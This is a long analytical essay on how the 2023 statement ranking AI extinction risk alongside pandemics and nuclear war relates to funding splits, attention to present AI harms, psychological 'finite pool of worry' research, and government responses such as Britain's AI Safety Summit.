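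The 2023 statement is a much more explicit hint because hundreds of specialists signed it, and a donor who acts on that hint isn't necessarily biased.

*Grouping Promotes Equality*, a paper in Psychological Science, reports that in hypothetical decisions about transplant organs, policymakers tended to maximise the total benefit when the patients appeared as one group, but moved towards equal shares when the patients were divided into two arbitrary groups. Patients and students can have a claim to equal treatment, but dangers can't, so concern for fairness should have less influence on how people divide money among AI, pandemics and nuclear war, unless the person with the money is thinking of the researchers who work on each.

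### Company budgets

Companies divide real money among divisions that have no moral claim to an equal share. Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011), in *Corporate Capital Allocation*, found in company records that firms lean towards equal investment in each business unit, whatever the number of units. Economists had usually attributed this to managers of weak divisions lobbying headquarters for money. So Bardolet and colleagues also asked experienced managers to allocate an imaginary firm's money, with nobody to lobby them. The managers' allocations still depended on how the researchers had split the firm into divisions.

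Some of this is deliberate. Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes (2020), in *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, surveyed the finance chiefs of 115 Western European companies with several lines of business. At least sometimes, 47% of them spread money more evenly than financial criteria alone would suggest, and 24% never did. Of those who did so, 37% gave as an important reason that a division's budget tells people about its future in the company. A minister might keep up a nuclear programme for the same reason, because a deep cut would tell allies and staff that the subject no longer mattered. (Only about one in nine of the companies contacted replied, so the percentages are rough.)

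*Project Portfolio Selection with Strategic Buckets* (Fügener, Schiffels and Thonemann, 2025) reports the cleanest experiment on categories and budgets. In it, 313 students in Cologne were given a budget for ten projects and paid according to the results. There were 40 types of project, all at the same price, ranging from safe ones with a small expected profit to risky ones with a large expected profit. Most participants first had to decide how many projects to take from each category. The categories didn't limit what anyone could buy, so a participant who knew what they wanted could have bought the same ten projects in every version of the experiment.

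| Categories on offer | Budget share of the five riskiest types | Share under an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Types 1–35 and types 36–40 | 60% | 50% |
| Types 1–30 and types 31–40 | 30% | 25% |
| Types 1–30, types 31–35 and types 36–40 | 40% | 33% |

Moving one category boundary doubled the money that went to identical projects. The effect was larger for types 31–35, which got about 6% of the budget when they shared a category with 30 safer types and 34% when they had their own.

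Fügener and colleagues also describe a conglomerate whose headquarters thought its local managers were too cautious. Headquarters asked them to report spending on high-risk projects as a separate item, and that spending rose. This is only one company, but it shows how someone could use a list to correct an existing bias. The 2023 statement's organisers thought the world neglected AI risk, and they similarly gave AI its own place on a short list of global priorities.

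Nobody appears to have tested whether reading a joint-risk statement changes how people divide money among AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The XPT's question about an extra $10,000 comes closest, but the organisers weren't testing whether a different list would have changed the answers.

### What an even split costs

Suppose a government has 90 units to spend on the three dangers. The benefit from spending *x* units on one of them is

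benefit = *w* × ln(*x*)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the weight *w* combines how much the danger matters with how well money works against it. The logarithm makes each extra unit worth less than the one before, and the marginal return is *w*/*x*. The government does best when this is the same for all three, since otherwise it could gain by moving a unit from one to another. With weights of 6, 3 and 1, that means spending 54, 27 and 9, where every marginal return is 1/9.

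An even split gives each danger 30. The next unit would then do six times as much good on the heaviest danger (6/30) as on the lightest (1/30). To put a price on the mistake, one can ask how large an evenly divided budget *B* would have to be to do as much good as the best division of 90:

10 × ln(*B*/3) = 6 ln(54) + 3 ln(27) + ln(9) ≈ 36.02

which gives *B* ≈ 110. The government would need 22% more money to make up for dividing it evenly. That is a substantial loss, but perhaps a smaller one than the lopsided weights suggest, because the logarithm punishes starving a danger much more than overfunding one.

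When all three dangers get 30 units each, the loss is the same whichever one has the largest weight. Merging two of them into one budget line makes the loss depend on which danger has the largest weight. In the table below, the government splits its 90 units evenly between the lines on its budget form, and then evenly within each line. The last two columns show how much money it would need, divided in the same proportions, to match the best use of 90 units. In one column, AI has a weight of 6, pandemics 3 and nuclear war 1. In the other, AI has a weight of 1, pandemics 6 and nuclear war 3.

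| Lines on the form | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear war | Needed if AI is heaviest | Needed if AI is lightest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three separate | 30 | 30 | 30 | 110 | 110 |
| AI; the other two together | 45 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 97 | 137 |
| Pandemics; the other two together | 22.5 | 45 | 22.5 | 119 | 97 |
| Nuclear war; the other two together | 22.5 | 22.5 | 45 | 137 | 119 |

Giving AI its own line greatly reduces the loss if AI deserves the most money, but greatly increases it if AI deserves the least. The wording of the 2023 statement fits either of the first two rows. A reader who notices three named risks may think of splitting the money into thirds, while one who notices "AI" and "other societal-scale risks" may think of splitting it in half.

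So far we have compared an even split with a perfect budget, but real budgets aren't perfect. If the government now spends 1 unit on AI, 59 on pandemics and 30 on nuclear war, a push towards an even split would move money from pandemics to AI and leave spending on nuclear war unchanged.

If AI is the greatest danger, each step from the starting budget toward an even split helps. The government would need about 690 units, divided in the starting proportions, to match the best use of 90 units, but only 110 if it divided them evenly.

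If AI is the lightest danger, moving toward an even split still helps at first. The starting budget is fairly good, since 103 units divided the same way would do as much good as the best split of 90, but it gives AI only 1 unit when AI should get 9. The budget improves until AI has between 8 and 9 units. Each further unit makes it worse, though it remains better than the starting budget until AI has nearly 26. At 30 units each, the government is worse off than when it started. If λ is the weight people give to the even split, any value up to about 0.85 beats the starting budget, and the best is about 0.26.

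Someone who thinks AI is overrated could therefore welcome a mild push towards evenness, provided that AI is getting almost nothing. But this conclusion depends on the logarithm, which makes the first unit spent on any danger extremely valuable. Suppose other governments and companies already do 20 units' worth of work on each danger, so that the benefit is *w* × ln(*x* + 20). The best division of the 90 units is then about 67 for the heaviest danger, 23 for the middle one and nothing for the lightest. If AI were the lightest, moving even one unit to it would do harm. People who disagree about funding a neglected risk often disagree about whether the cheap and effective work is still unfunded.

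### Where the money has gone

The largest private funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which used the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It also funds work against engineered pandemics, and Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives totals for both:

| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity | AI's share of the two |
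|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 85% |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 84% |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million by about September | Year incomplete |

Both budgets roughly doubled in 2025, and the ratio between them hardly changed. This funder was far from an even split and wasn't moving towards one, regardless of which lists its staff had read.

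Other donors' giving is growing quickly too. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, lists about a dozen funders whose giving to AI safety totals roughly $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. Many entries are guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to each other. Even so, Manheim's estimate of a few tens of millions of dollars a year for the whole field of AI risk is now far out of date.

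Private funding for nuclear risk, by contrast, fell. The MacArthur Foundation, for years one of the largest private funders of nuclear policy work, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field, and it made its final grants over the next few years. An outside evaluation had found no clear path to its main goal of ending the production of material for nuclear weapons and reducing existing stocks. Estimates from around that time put all private spending on nuclear risk at roughly $30 million to $50 million a year, and MacArthur accounted for a large part of the higher figure. Because MacArthur made its decision two years before the May 2023 statement, a fall in nuclear funding after the statement may not be due to the new interest in AI.

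Governments have the opposite priorities. In both 2023 and 2024, the US Congress gave the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency about $2.5 billion for non-proliferation, which includes securing bomb-grade material abroad. In 2024 it gave the country's new AI Safety Institute up to $10 million, or 1/250 as much. These figures leave out other federal spending on AI safety and the far larger cost of nuclear weapons, which some people would count as preventing war through deterrence. Britain moved earlier on AI, announcing £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models in April 2023, five weeks before the statement.

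Pandemic budgets have changed in response to Covid-19 and American politics. Emergency spending rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. In 2022 the White House asked Congress for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress did not approve it. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled nearly $500 million of mRNA vaccine projects, the type of vaccine that manufacturers had produced quickly against Covid-19.

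A push towards equal shares would therefore take money away from AI at Coefficient Giving and add money for AI in Washington. A donor can also have good reason to give unevenly when governments spend unevenly. Suppose the three dangers have equal weights, and governments already spend 5 units on AI and 50 on each of the others. A donor with 90 units who wants equal marginal returns should bring every total up to 65 by giving 60 to AI and 15 to each of the others. An observer who looked only at the donor's budget would wrongly conclude that the donor thought AI four times as important as each of the others.

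### How funders draw the categories

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes something close to this rule. Historically, the organisation has tried to equalise marginal returns within causes, and sometimes across them, by moving money to where the return is higher. It keeps AI and biosecurity in separate funds under one head of grantmaking, with another fund for work that cuts across global catastrophic risks. When it announced its new name, it described the two as different problems, and said the answer to new bioweapons was better detection and response, while the answer to AI was technical and policy safeguards.

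The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, groups causes differently. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, its programme on "AI resilience" covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. A grant for screening orders of synthetic DNA could count as biosecurity at Coefficient Giving and as AI at the OpenAI Foundation. The bulletin's forecast for 2026 includes $250 million from the foundation, all counted as AI safety, so part of the apparent boom in AI safety funding may be money for preventing pandemics.

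If funders behave like the managers and students in the experiments, these boundaries also affect how much money each danger gets, and biosecurity should get more as one of a few separate funds than as one of four topics inside an AI programme. Nobody seems to have tested this in philanthropy, but the example of Coefficient Giving shows that the pull towards an even split can be weak. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports, so an even split would give AI safety about 8% of the money. In 2025, AI safety got about a third of the total, which was just over $1 billion.

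### What else moved the totals

The head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity work pointed to AI progress to explain why AI funding has grown so fast. Many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they did, AI agents have become good at writing software, and the leading companies' revenues have grown at an unprecedented rate. The organisation also expects many new donors and wants the field to be ready to use their money well. The explanation doesn't mention the 2023 statement.

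The CEO also writes in the letter that money for AI safety now achieves more than it used to. Early in 2025, staff concluded that more capable models had made useful safety experiments easier, so progress now depended mainly on money and talent. Giving to technical AI safety research, one part of the AI total, rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Under the priority rule, the greater effect of each dollar is a good reason to spend more on AI even if estimates of the danger haven't changed.

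A few decisions can also change the totals substantially. In March 2026 the funder's CEO wrote that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. In August alone, the funder committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. One grant of $160 million, to a new research organisation, Resolution, was about as much as the funder had given to biosecurity so far that year.

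Comparing funding in the years before and after the statement would require consistent figures, which are hard to find. The Chronicle of Philanthropy put Open Philanthropy's total giving to AI safety at more than $580 million, including $30 million for OpenAI in 2017. The funder's own figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to $519 million. That would leave only about $60 million for all the earlier years, half of it for OpenAI, so the two counts probably cover different grants or end at different dates. The period before the statement is also an unusual baseline, because the FTX Future Fund, which had supported both AI safety and pandemic preparedness, collapsed with its parent cryptocurrency exchange in November 2022, six months before the statement, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that same month.

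Even perfect funding figures would not show whether the statement shaped funders' priorities or resulted from them. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, and by the end of 2022 its grantees included the Center for AI Safety, which published the statement. The statement may be more a result of Open Philanthropy's priorities than an influence on them.

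## Does concern about AI extinction take attention from other harms?

The complaint that concern about AI extinction crowds out other problems, by taking attention or money from them, is difficult to check because attention is harder to trace than grant money. Critics of the 2023 statement made two such claims. One is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and disinformation. The other is that adding AI to the list of global priorities draws attention away from pandemics and nuclear war. Either could be true without the other, because the officials who regulate facial recognition are rarely the ones who negotiate arms treaties.

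### The case that extinction distracts from present harms

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan published *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* on the same day as the statement. They thought that most signatories expected runaway AI to require a scientific advance that nobody could predict, but that existing systems were already doing harm that governments could reduce now. They also expected a "rogue human" using AI to become dangerous long before a rogue machine did, and doubted that a society unwilling to deal with present AI harms would deal with future ones. In terms of *p* × *s* × *r*, they mostly argued that *r* is higher for present harms. They still wanted people to discuss extreme risks, but not to let those risks dominate the conversation.

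Their argument about timing is less persuasive to anyone who accepts the September 2026 warnings that AI could kill everyone within ten years. But their point about practice doesn't depend on timing.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in July 2023 by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers (three in Montreal and one at Google), gave a fuller account of how the distraction might happen. The researchers pointed out that governments pass only so many laws a year and academics can study only so many problems. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so public debate tends to converge on a few subjects. Rules can also conflict. Restricting the open release of AI models might stop a dangerous system from spreading, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

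Richards and colleagues claimed that prioritising extinction may impair work on known harms, but that prioritising known harms does not impair work on extinction. Their reason seems to be that work on present problems, such as manipulation by chatbots, also reduces the extreme risk. That may be true of some problems, but the time ministers spend on deepfakes still leaves them less time for extinction risk.

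*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in Nature, argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for AI, which brings AI companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also objected that a narrow group of executives and technologists was dominating the discussion. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the journal that the industry's letters were limiting who counts as an expert. A survey of public worry can't resolve her concern about who gets heard, because a parliamentary inquiry could spend as many hours on bias as before and still hear mostly from company heads.

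The distraction argument persists, including among some people who take long-term risks seriously. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that such risks deserve attention but objects to giving superintelligence "outsized attention" when highly capable models already need governing.

### Replies to the argument

The blogger Scott Alexander has argued that one worry seldom reduces another by an equal amount, and that worries can support each other. Someone who reads that a company can't stop its chatbot from giving dangerous advice may find it easier to believe that the company couldn't control a more powerful system. Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, took a similar view in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. One researcher regretted taking part in her latest survey and called vague talk of extinction a "smokescreen"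 for more urgent issues. Grace answered that the concerns "all add together" as reasons to be careful with AI. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concedes that people sometimes use one worry to push another aside, but advises readers to presume that claims of distraction are false.

In July 2023, the philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly replied to the journal Nature in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), calling it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. Price revised the paper alone that October as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023). He added that time and money are finite and that someone has to choose, but he thinks this favours dealing with short-term and long-term risks together, because specialists who work on only one may duplicate effort or miss connections.

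Price mainly argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it needs to be before people take it seriously. As a crude standard, he suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he thinks the acceptable risk for a technology that could end the species should be lower still. Anyone dismissing extinction from AI would therefore have to show that it is extremely unlikely, and he doubts that Nature's editors could. This is a good reply to people who want the subject dropped. It is less useful against Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, who wanted it discussed but given less weight, because a threshold for taking a risk seriously doesn't determine how much attention the risk should get.

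Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give the most systematic reply in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They break the distraction argument into four alleged effects of talk about extinction. For each, they ask whether the effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take anything away from present harms.

- **More hype and investment.** Money for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT explains this more simply, and some of the money could go to reducing present harms.
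- **Executives dominating policy debates.** Company heads are prominent, but they were in other industries too, usually while playing risks down.
- **Companies steering discussion towards the future.** Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence of this, and thought it would be a risky strategy because frightened voters tend to want regulation.
- **Politicians legislating for future AI.** California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in 2024 and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

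They concluded that the argument was largely unsupported, but that some distraction could occur. For example, someone focused on bias might work on cleaning models' training data, which someone focused on extinction might consider useless.

The California example is weaker than it looks. A veto shows that a bill failed, but legislators, their staff and campaigners had still spent months on it, and the distraction argument is about that time. The deepfake bills show that present harms weren't ignored, but they can't show how many more bills would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. (One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, though that doesn't affect the logic.)

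Some of this dispute is about the values of *p*, *s* and *r*, and two people who agreed on them for every AI harm would have little left to argue about. If extinction from AI has the higher marginal return, moving attention towards it is an improvement, and people who think so shouldn't need to deny that attention shifts.

### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people less worried about present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they report three online experiments run between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Nobody took part in more than one.

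Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read about AI as a catastrophic risk, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

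The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines compared with reading nothing. The last column is the probability of a result at least that strong if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted probability |
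|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
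| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results for immediate harm goes in the direction the distraction argument predicts. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would have less impact, and the result only just missed significance after the adjustment. The larger third experiment found a small change in the other direction. The simple average of the two results is a fall in perceived impact of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale.

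The third experiment's result wasn't significant, but it could still hide a real effect. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points for impact and −0.2 to +0.3 for likelihood, which allows for a slight distraction but not a large one. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

Participants in the experiment saw the headlines once and answered straight away, so the results can't show what months of coverage would do. By 2024, many in the control group had probably already read about AI and extinction, which would shrink any difference between the groups. Participants also rated each harm separately, and someone can rate two harms at 8 out of 10 but write to a politician about only one of them. None of the groups tested the effect of listing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as the 2023 statement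 did. The researchers asked about the importance of other social issues in the first experiment, but their article concentrates on AI's own harms.

Hoes concluded in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks from treating AI as human, similarly counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to agendas, funding, expertise and regulation.

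### The finite pool of worry

The claim about pandemics and nuclear war also has a psychological version, called the "finite pool of worry". This is the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one risk, they worry less about others. The Association for Psychological Science credits the term to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who used it in 1991.

*Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (Weber, 2006) describes a test in which Argentine farmers made planting decisions in two scenarios. In each, they rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about politics, the weather, the cost of supplies and crop prices. The second scenario added a forecast of bad weather. Worry about the weather rose, but worry about politics fell, although nothing political had changed. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics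 also tended to worry less about the weather, with a correlation of about −0.5. They rated each worry separately, so a higher score for one didn't require a lower score for another.

Weber's other example was that Americans seemed less concerned about the environment and civil liberties after the attacks of 11 September 2001. She warned that raising alarm about global warming could likewise reduce concern about other risks. If she was right, the 2023 statement might make people less worried about pandemics and nuclear war, the two dangers it names beside AI.

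Covid-19 provided a much larger test, because worry about one danger rose suddenly almost everywhere. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, 2023) followed reactions in the United States, Italy and China. An earlier presentation, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), describes the data, which included about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles from December 2019 to August 2020.

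As attention to Covid-19 increased, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but worry about them didn't. People who became more worried about Covid-19 tended to become more worried about the climate too, only partly because some saw a connection between the virus and climate change. Sisco and colleagues concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

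A British study also found that worry about climate change barely changed during the pandemic, while attention to it fell. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020. Three of four measures of how serious they considered climate change showed no significant difference, and the fourth fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, compared with 33% for Covid-19. But the share of British Twitter posts containing the word "climate" fell by 56%, from 0.145% to 0.064%.

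| Measure in Britain | Before the pandemic | During it |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of climate change (four survey questions) | Baseline | Three unchanged, one slightly lower |
| Posts containing "climate" | 0.145% | 0.064% |

Climate's share of posts can fall even when people post about it as much as before, if they post more about other things. The year between the surveys also included large climate protests and the Australian wildfires, which could have raised concern while the virus lowered it. Evensen and colleagues thought this unlikely to explain the whole result. They suggested instead that climate change had become a permanent part of many people's pool of worry since the 2008 financial crisis, when studies found that concern about it did fall.

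Other findings suggest that worry about one threat can reduce worry about another. Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022) quotes a study of tweets from 2019 to 2021, in which posts about the climate contained less fear and anger as Covid-19 cases rose. The researchers took this as support for a finite pool of worry, but the people still posting about the climate during the pandemic may have been a calmer group. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of young people's mental health, notes that some studies found less worry about the climate during armed conflicts, but calls the overall evidence mixed.

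Psychologists at CU Boulder found that directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even briefly, can make it seem more frightening and more worth reducing (CU Boulder, 2020). A danger that drops out of the news could therefore seem less serious later, though Evensen and colleagues saw almost no sign of this in the first months of the pandemic.

The same finding implies that the 2023 statement might make readers slightly more concerned about pandemics and nuclear war by naming them, which a statement about AI alone wouldn't do.

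The Covid-19 studies make it unlikely that the statement reduced worry about nuclear war or pandemics by much. In Britain, posts containing "covid" were ten times as common in mid-2020 as posts containing "climate" had been before the pandemic, and people were living under lockdown. If the pandemic barely reduced concern about the climate, a sentence about AI and a few days of headlines probably did less. British polls fit this, since the share of people naming nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction rose between 2022 and 2023 along with the share naming AI. The inference is weaker for newer worries, which may be easier to displace than concern about climate change was.

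### Hearings, headlines and specialist staff

Public attention seemed to be limited during Covid-19, and official attention is limited too, because a committee has a fixed number of hearing days. Which subjects lose time to AI extinction depends on which ones share a committee with it. Suppose a parliamentary technology committee holds 20 days of hearings a year, with 4 on AI, all about present harms. The 2023 statement then leads it to spend 3 days on extinction. If the total for AI stays at 4, present harms drop from 4 days to 1. If new interest in AI raises the total to 8, present harms rise to 5 days, and subjects such as broadband and space lose 4. In either case, nuclear weapons lose no time if the defence committee covers them.

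In 2023, extinction risk took up a small share of one set of policy meetings on AI and a large share of another. In the autumn, Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, held nine forums on AI for senators. One was about alignment and "doomsday scenarios", while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. The fourth dealt with harms to society such as unfairness and threats to democracy. The organisers said that existing international and national processes were better suited to present harms. This division is reasonable, but it only keeps attention on present harms if those other processes get enough time.

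*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called fears that AI threatens human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, including cyber attacks and disinformation.

Specialist staff are also scarce, and Britain's AI Safety Institute has narrowed its work. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and, as Fortune (2025) reported, said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said he was deeply concerned.

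This took attention from at least one present harm, but concern about extinction wasn't clearly the cause. In a letter to Parliament, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, described the institute's subjects as serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle 2025). The last three already happen. The institute's chair also said that its focus had been on security from the start. So the case is good evidence that an institution with limited staff has to choose among harms, but not that concern about extinction drove the choice. It also shows how an AI institute can contribute to work on another danger in the 2023 statement, since testing whether a model can help make a pathogen is also work on pandemics.

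Researchers could compare the number of news stories and legislative hearings on pandemics and nuclear war before and after May 2023, but a fall in either count wouldn't be enough to show that AI had crowded them out. Jarić (2023) points out that public attention to global issues tends to fade on its own, and interest in pandemics would have been falling from its Covid-19 peak anyway. Events in Ukraine also affect the count for nuclear war. To address this, researchers could borrow the design of the Covid-19 studies and check whether daily coverage of nuclear war and pandemics dropped unusually far when extinction from AI was in the headlines, such as during the week of the 2023 statement or the warnings of September 2026.

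The timing of a political decision can be misleading about whether concern about AI influenced it. Congress let parts of the main American law on pandemic preparedness lapse after the two parties had argued over drug shortages. This happened in September 2023, four months after the statement, so it could be mistaken for a sign that AI had drawn attention away from pandemics. In May 2025, after more than three years of talks, the members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement despite two years of growing concern about AI.

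The Covid-19 presentation by Sisco and colleagues suggests that attention to one threat may even increase attention to related subjects. Attention to the economy and unemployment rose with attention to the virus, presumably because the virus was closing businesses, while attention to terrorism fell. By analogy, news about AI could increase coverage of engineered pathogens, which feature in many accounts of how AI might kill people, and reduce coverage of natural influenza, which doesn't.

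Competition for attention seems strongest between AI extinction risk and AI's other harms, because the same committees, regulators, reporters and technical staff handle both. Nuclear weapons and public health mostly have their own ministries, budgets and experts, so they compete with AI mainly for the attention of heads of government, newspaper editors and others who deal with all three, and for the few biologists who understand AI models.

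## How did governments respond, and which institutions did they borrow?

Three leaders whose work covers AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons cited the 2023 statement within five months of its publication: Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister; António Guterres, the UN secretary-general; and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Quoting a sentence takes little effort, so we should look separately at what each of them said, which bodies they set up and what money they committed.

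### What they said

Sunak shared the statement online soon after it came out and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". According to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*, he told broadcasters that people would be concerned by reports that AI "poses an existential risk like pandemics or nuclear wars", and that he wanted to reassure them. In his version, pandemics and nuclear war became existential risks too.

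On 7 June the UK government announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. Its *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* said experts had warned that AI could endanger humanity "in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear weapons". The signatories had not said how the harm would happen. The same day, LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023) reported that Sunak appeared to accept the comparison but wanted to avoid "scaremongering".

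By October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) was quoting the sentence exactly, and he told people not to lose sleep over the risk. He placed losing control of AI among "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and added that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that leaders should act anyway, because the consequences would be so serious and the developers themselves were giving the warning. In terms of the rule *p* × *s* × *r*, he put *p* low and *s* very high. The Independent still covered the speech under the title *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics*, although Sunak had made no claim about scale.

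Guterres used a looser version in *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, telling reporters at a press briefing on 12 June 2023 that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war". He left out pandemics and turned a claim about priority into one about the size of the risk, as the Center for AI Safety's own press release had done. He also attributed the comparison to them instead of making it himself. The briefing was about online disinformation, and he immediately warned that AI must not distract the world from the damage digital technology was already doing.

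On 13 September 2023, von der Leyen quoted the statement exactly in her annual speech to the European Parliament (*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She then proposed "guardrails, governance and guiding innovation", none of which dealt specifically with extinction.

| Leader | Comparison | Body | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak | Loose in May and June, exact in October | Hosted a summit, founded the AI Safety Institute, proposed an expert panel | £100 million, announced before the statement |
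| Guterres | AI "on a par" with nuclear war | Favoured an agency like the nuclear one, promised an advisory body | None |
| Von der Leyen | Exact | Proposed a panel like the one on climate | None for safety, but computing time for start-ups |

At Sunak's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration doesn't mention extinction, nuclear war or pandemics.

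### What was already under way

Britain announced £100 million for an AI taskforce before the risk statement was published. The government's announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, was mostly about growth. Ministers wanted "sovereign" national capabilities, planned to spend the money on infrastructure and public-service procurement, and cited research that AI could triple productivity growth. They also called safety and reliability the most important capability to develop. By October, Sunak was describing the same £100 million as "more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world". In that speech he listed about £3.7 billion of technology spending, most of it on quantum computing and a supercomputer, with about 3% of the total going to the taskforce.

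The statement may therefore have influenced what the money was for more than how much there was. But ministers had started talking about extreme risks before it came out:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| March 2023 | Britain publishes a "pro-innovation" AI policy; the Future of Life Institute publishes its pause letter |
| 24 April 2023 | Britain announces the £100 million taskforce |
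| 11 May 2023 | Two committees of the European Parliament vote to add rules for large general-purpose models to the AI Act |
| 19–21 May 2023 | Leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, discuss AI in Hiroshima |
| 22 May 2023 | OpenAI's leaders propose an international agency for superintelligence, modelled on the nuclear one |
| 24 May 2023 | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
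| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the statement |
| 7 June 2023 | Britain announces the summit |

The meeting on 24 May is the most useful evidence. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that Sunak and the three executives discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". It also gives the taskforce a role in AI safety. All three executives signed the statement, which came out six days later. Sunak had therefore already heard the argument in person from some of the statement's most prominent signatories, and he would presumably have kept hearing it without the statement.

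Matt Clifford, who advised Sunak on the taskforce, also said that within two years AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans", as The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) reported on 5 June. Geoffrey Hinton had recently left Google to speak more freely about the dangers, and ChatGPT had given every government a reason to have some policy on AI.

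Guterres had other sources for the nuclear comparison. He told the briefing that the head of OpenAI had recently met the UN's senior managers, and a reporter mentioned OpenAI's proposal for a UN role.

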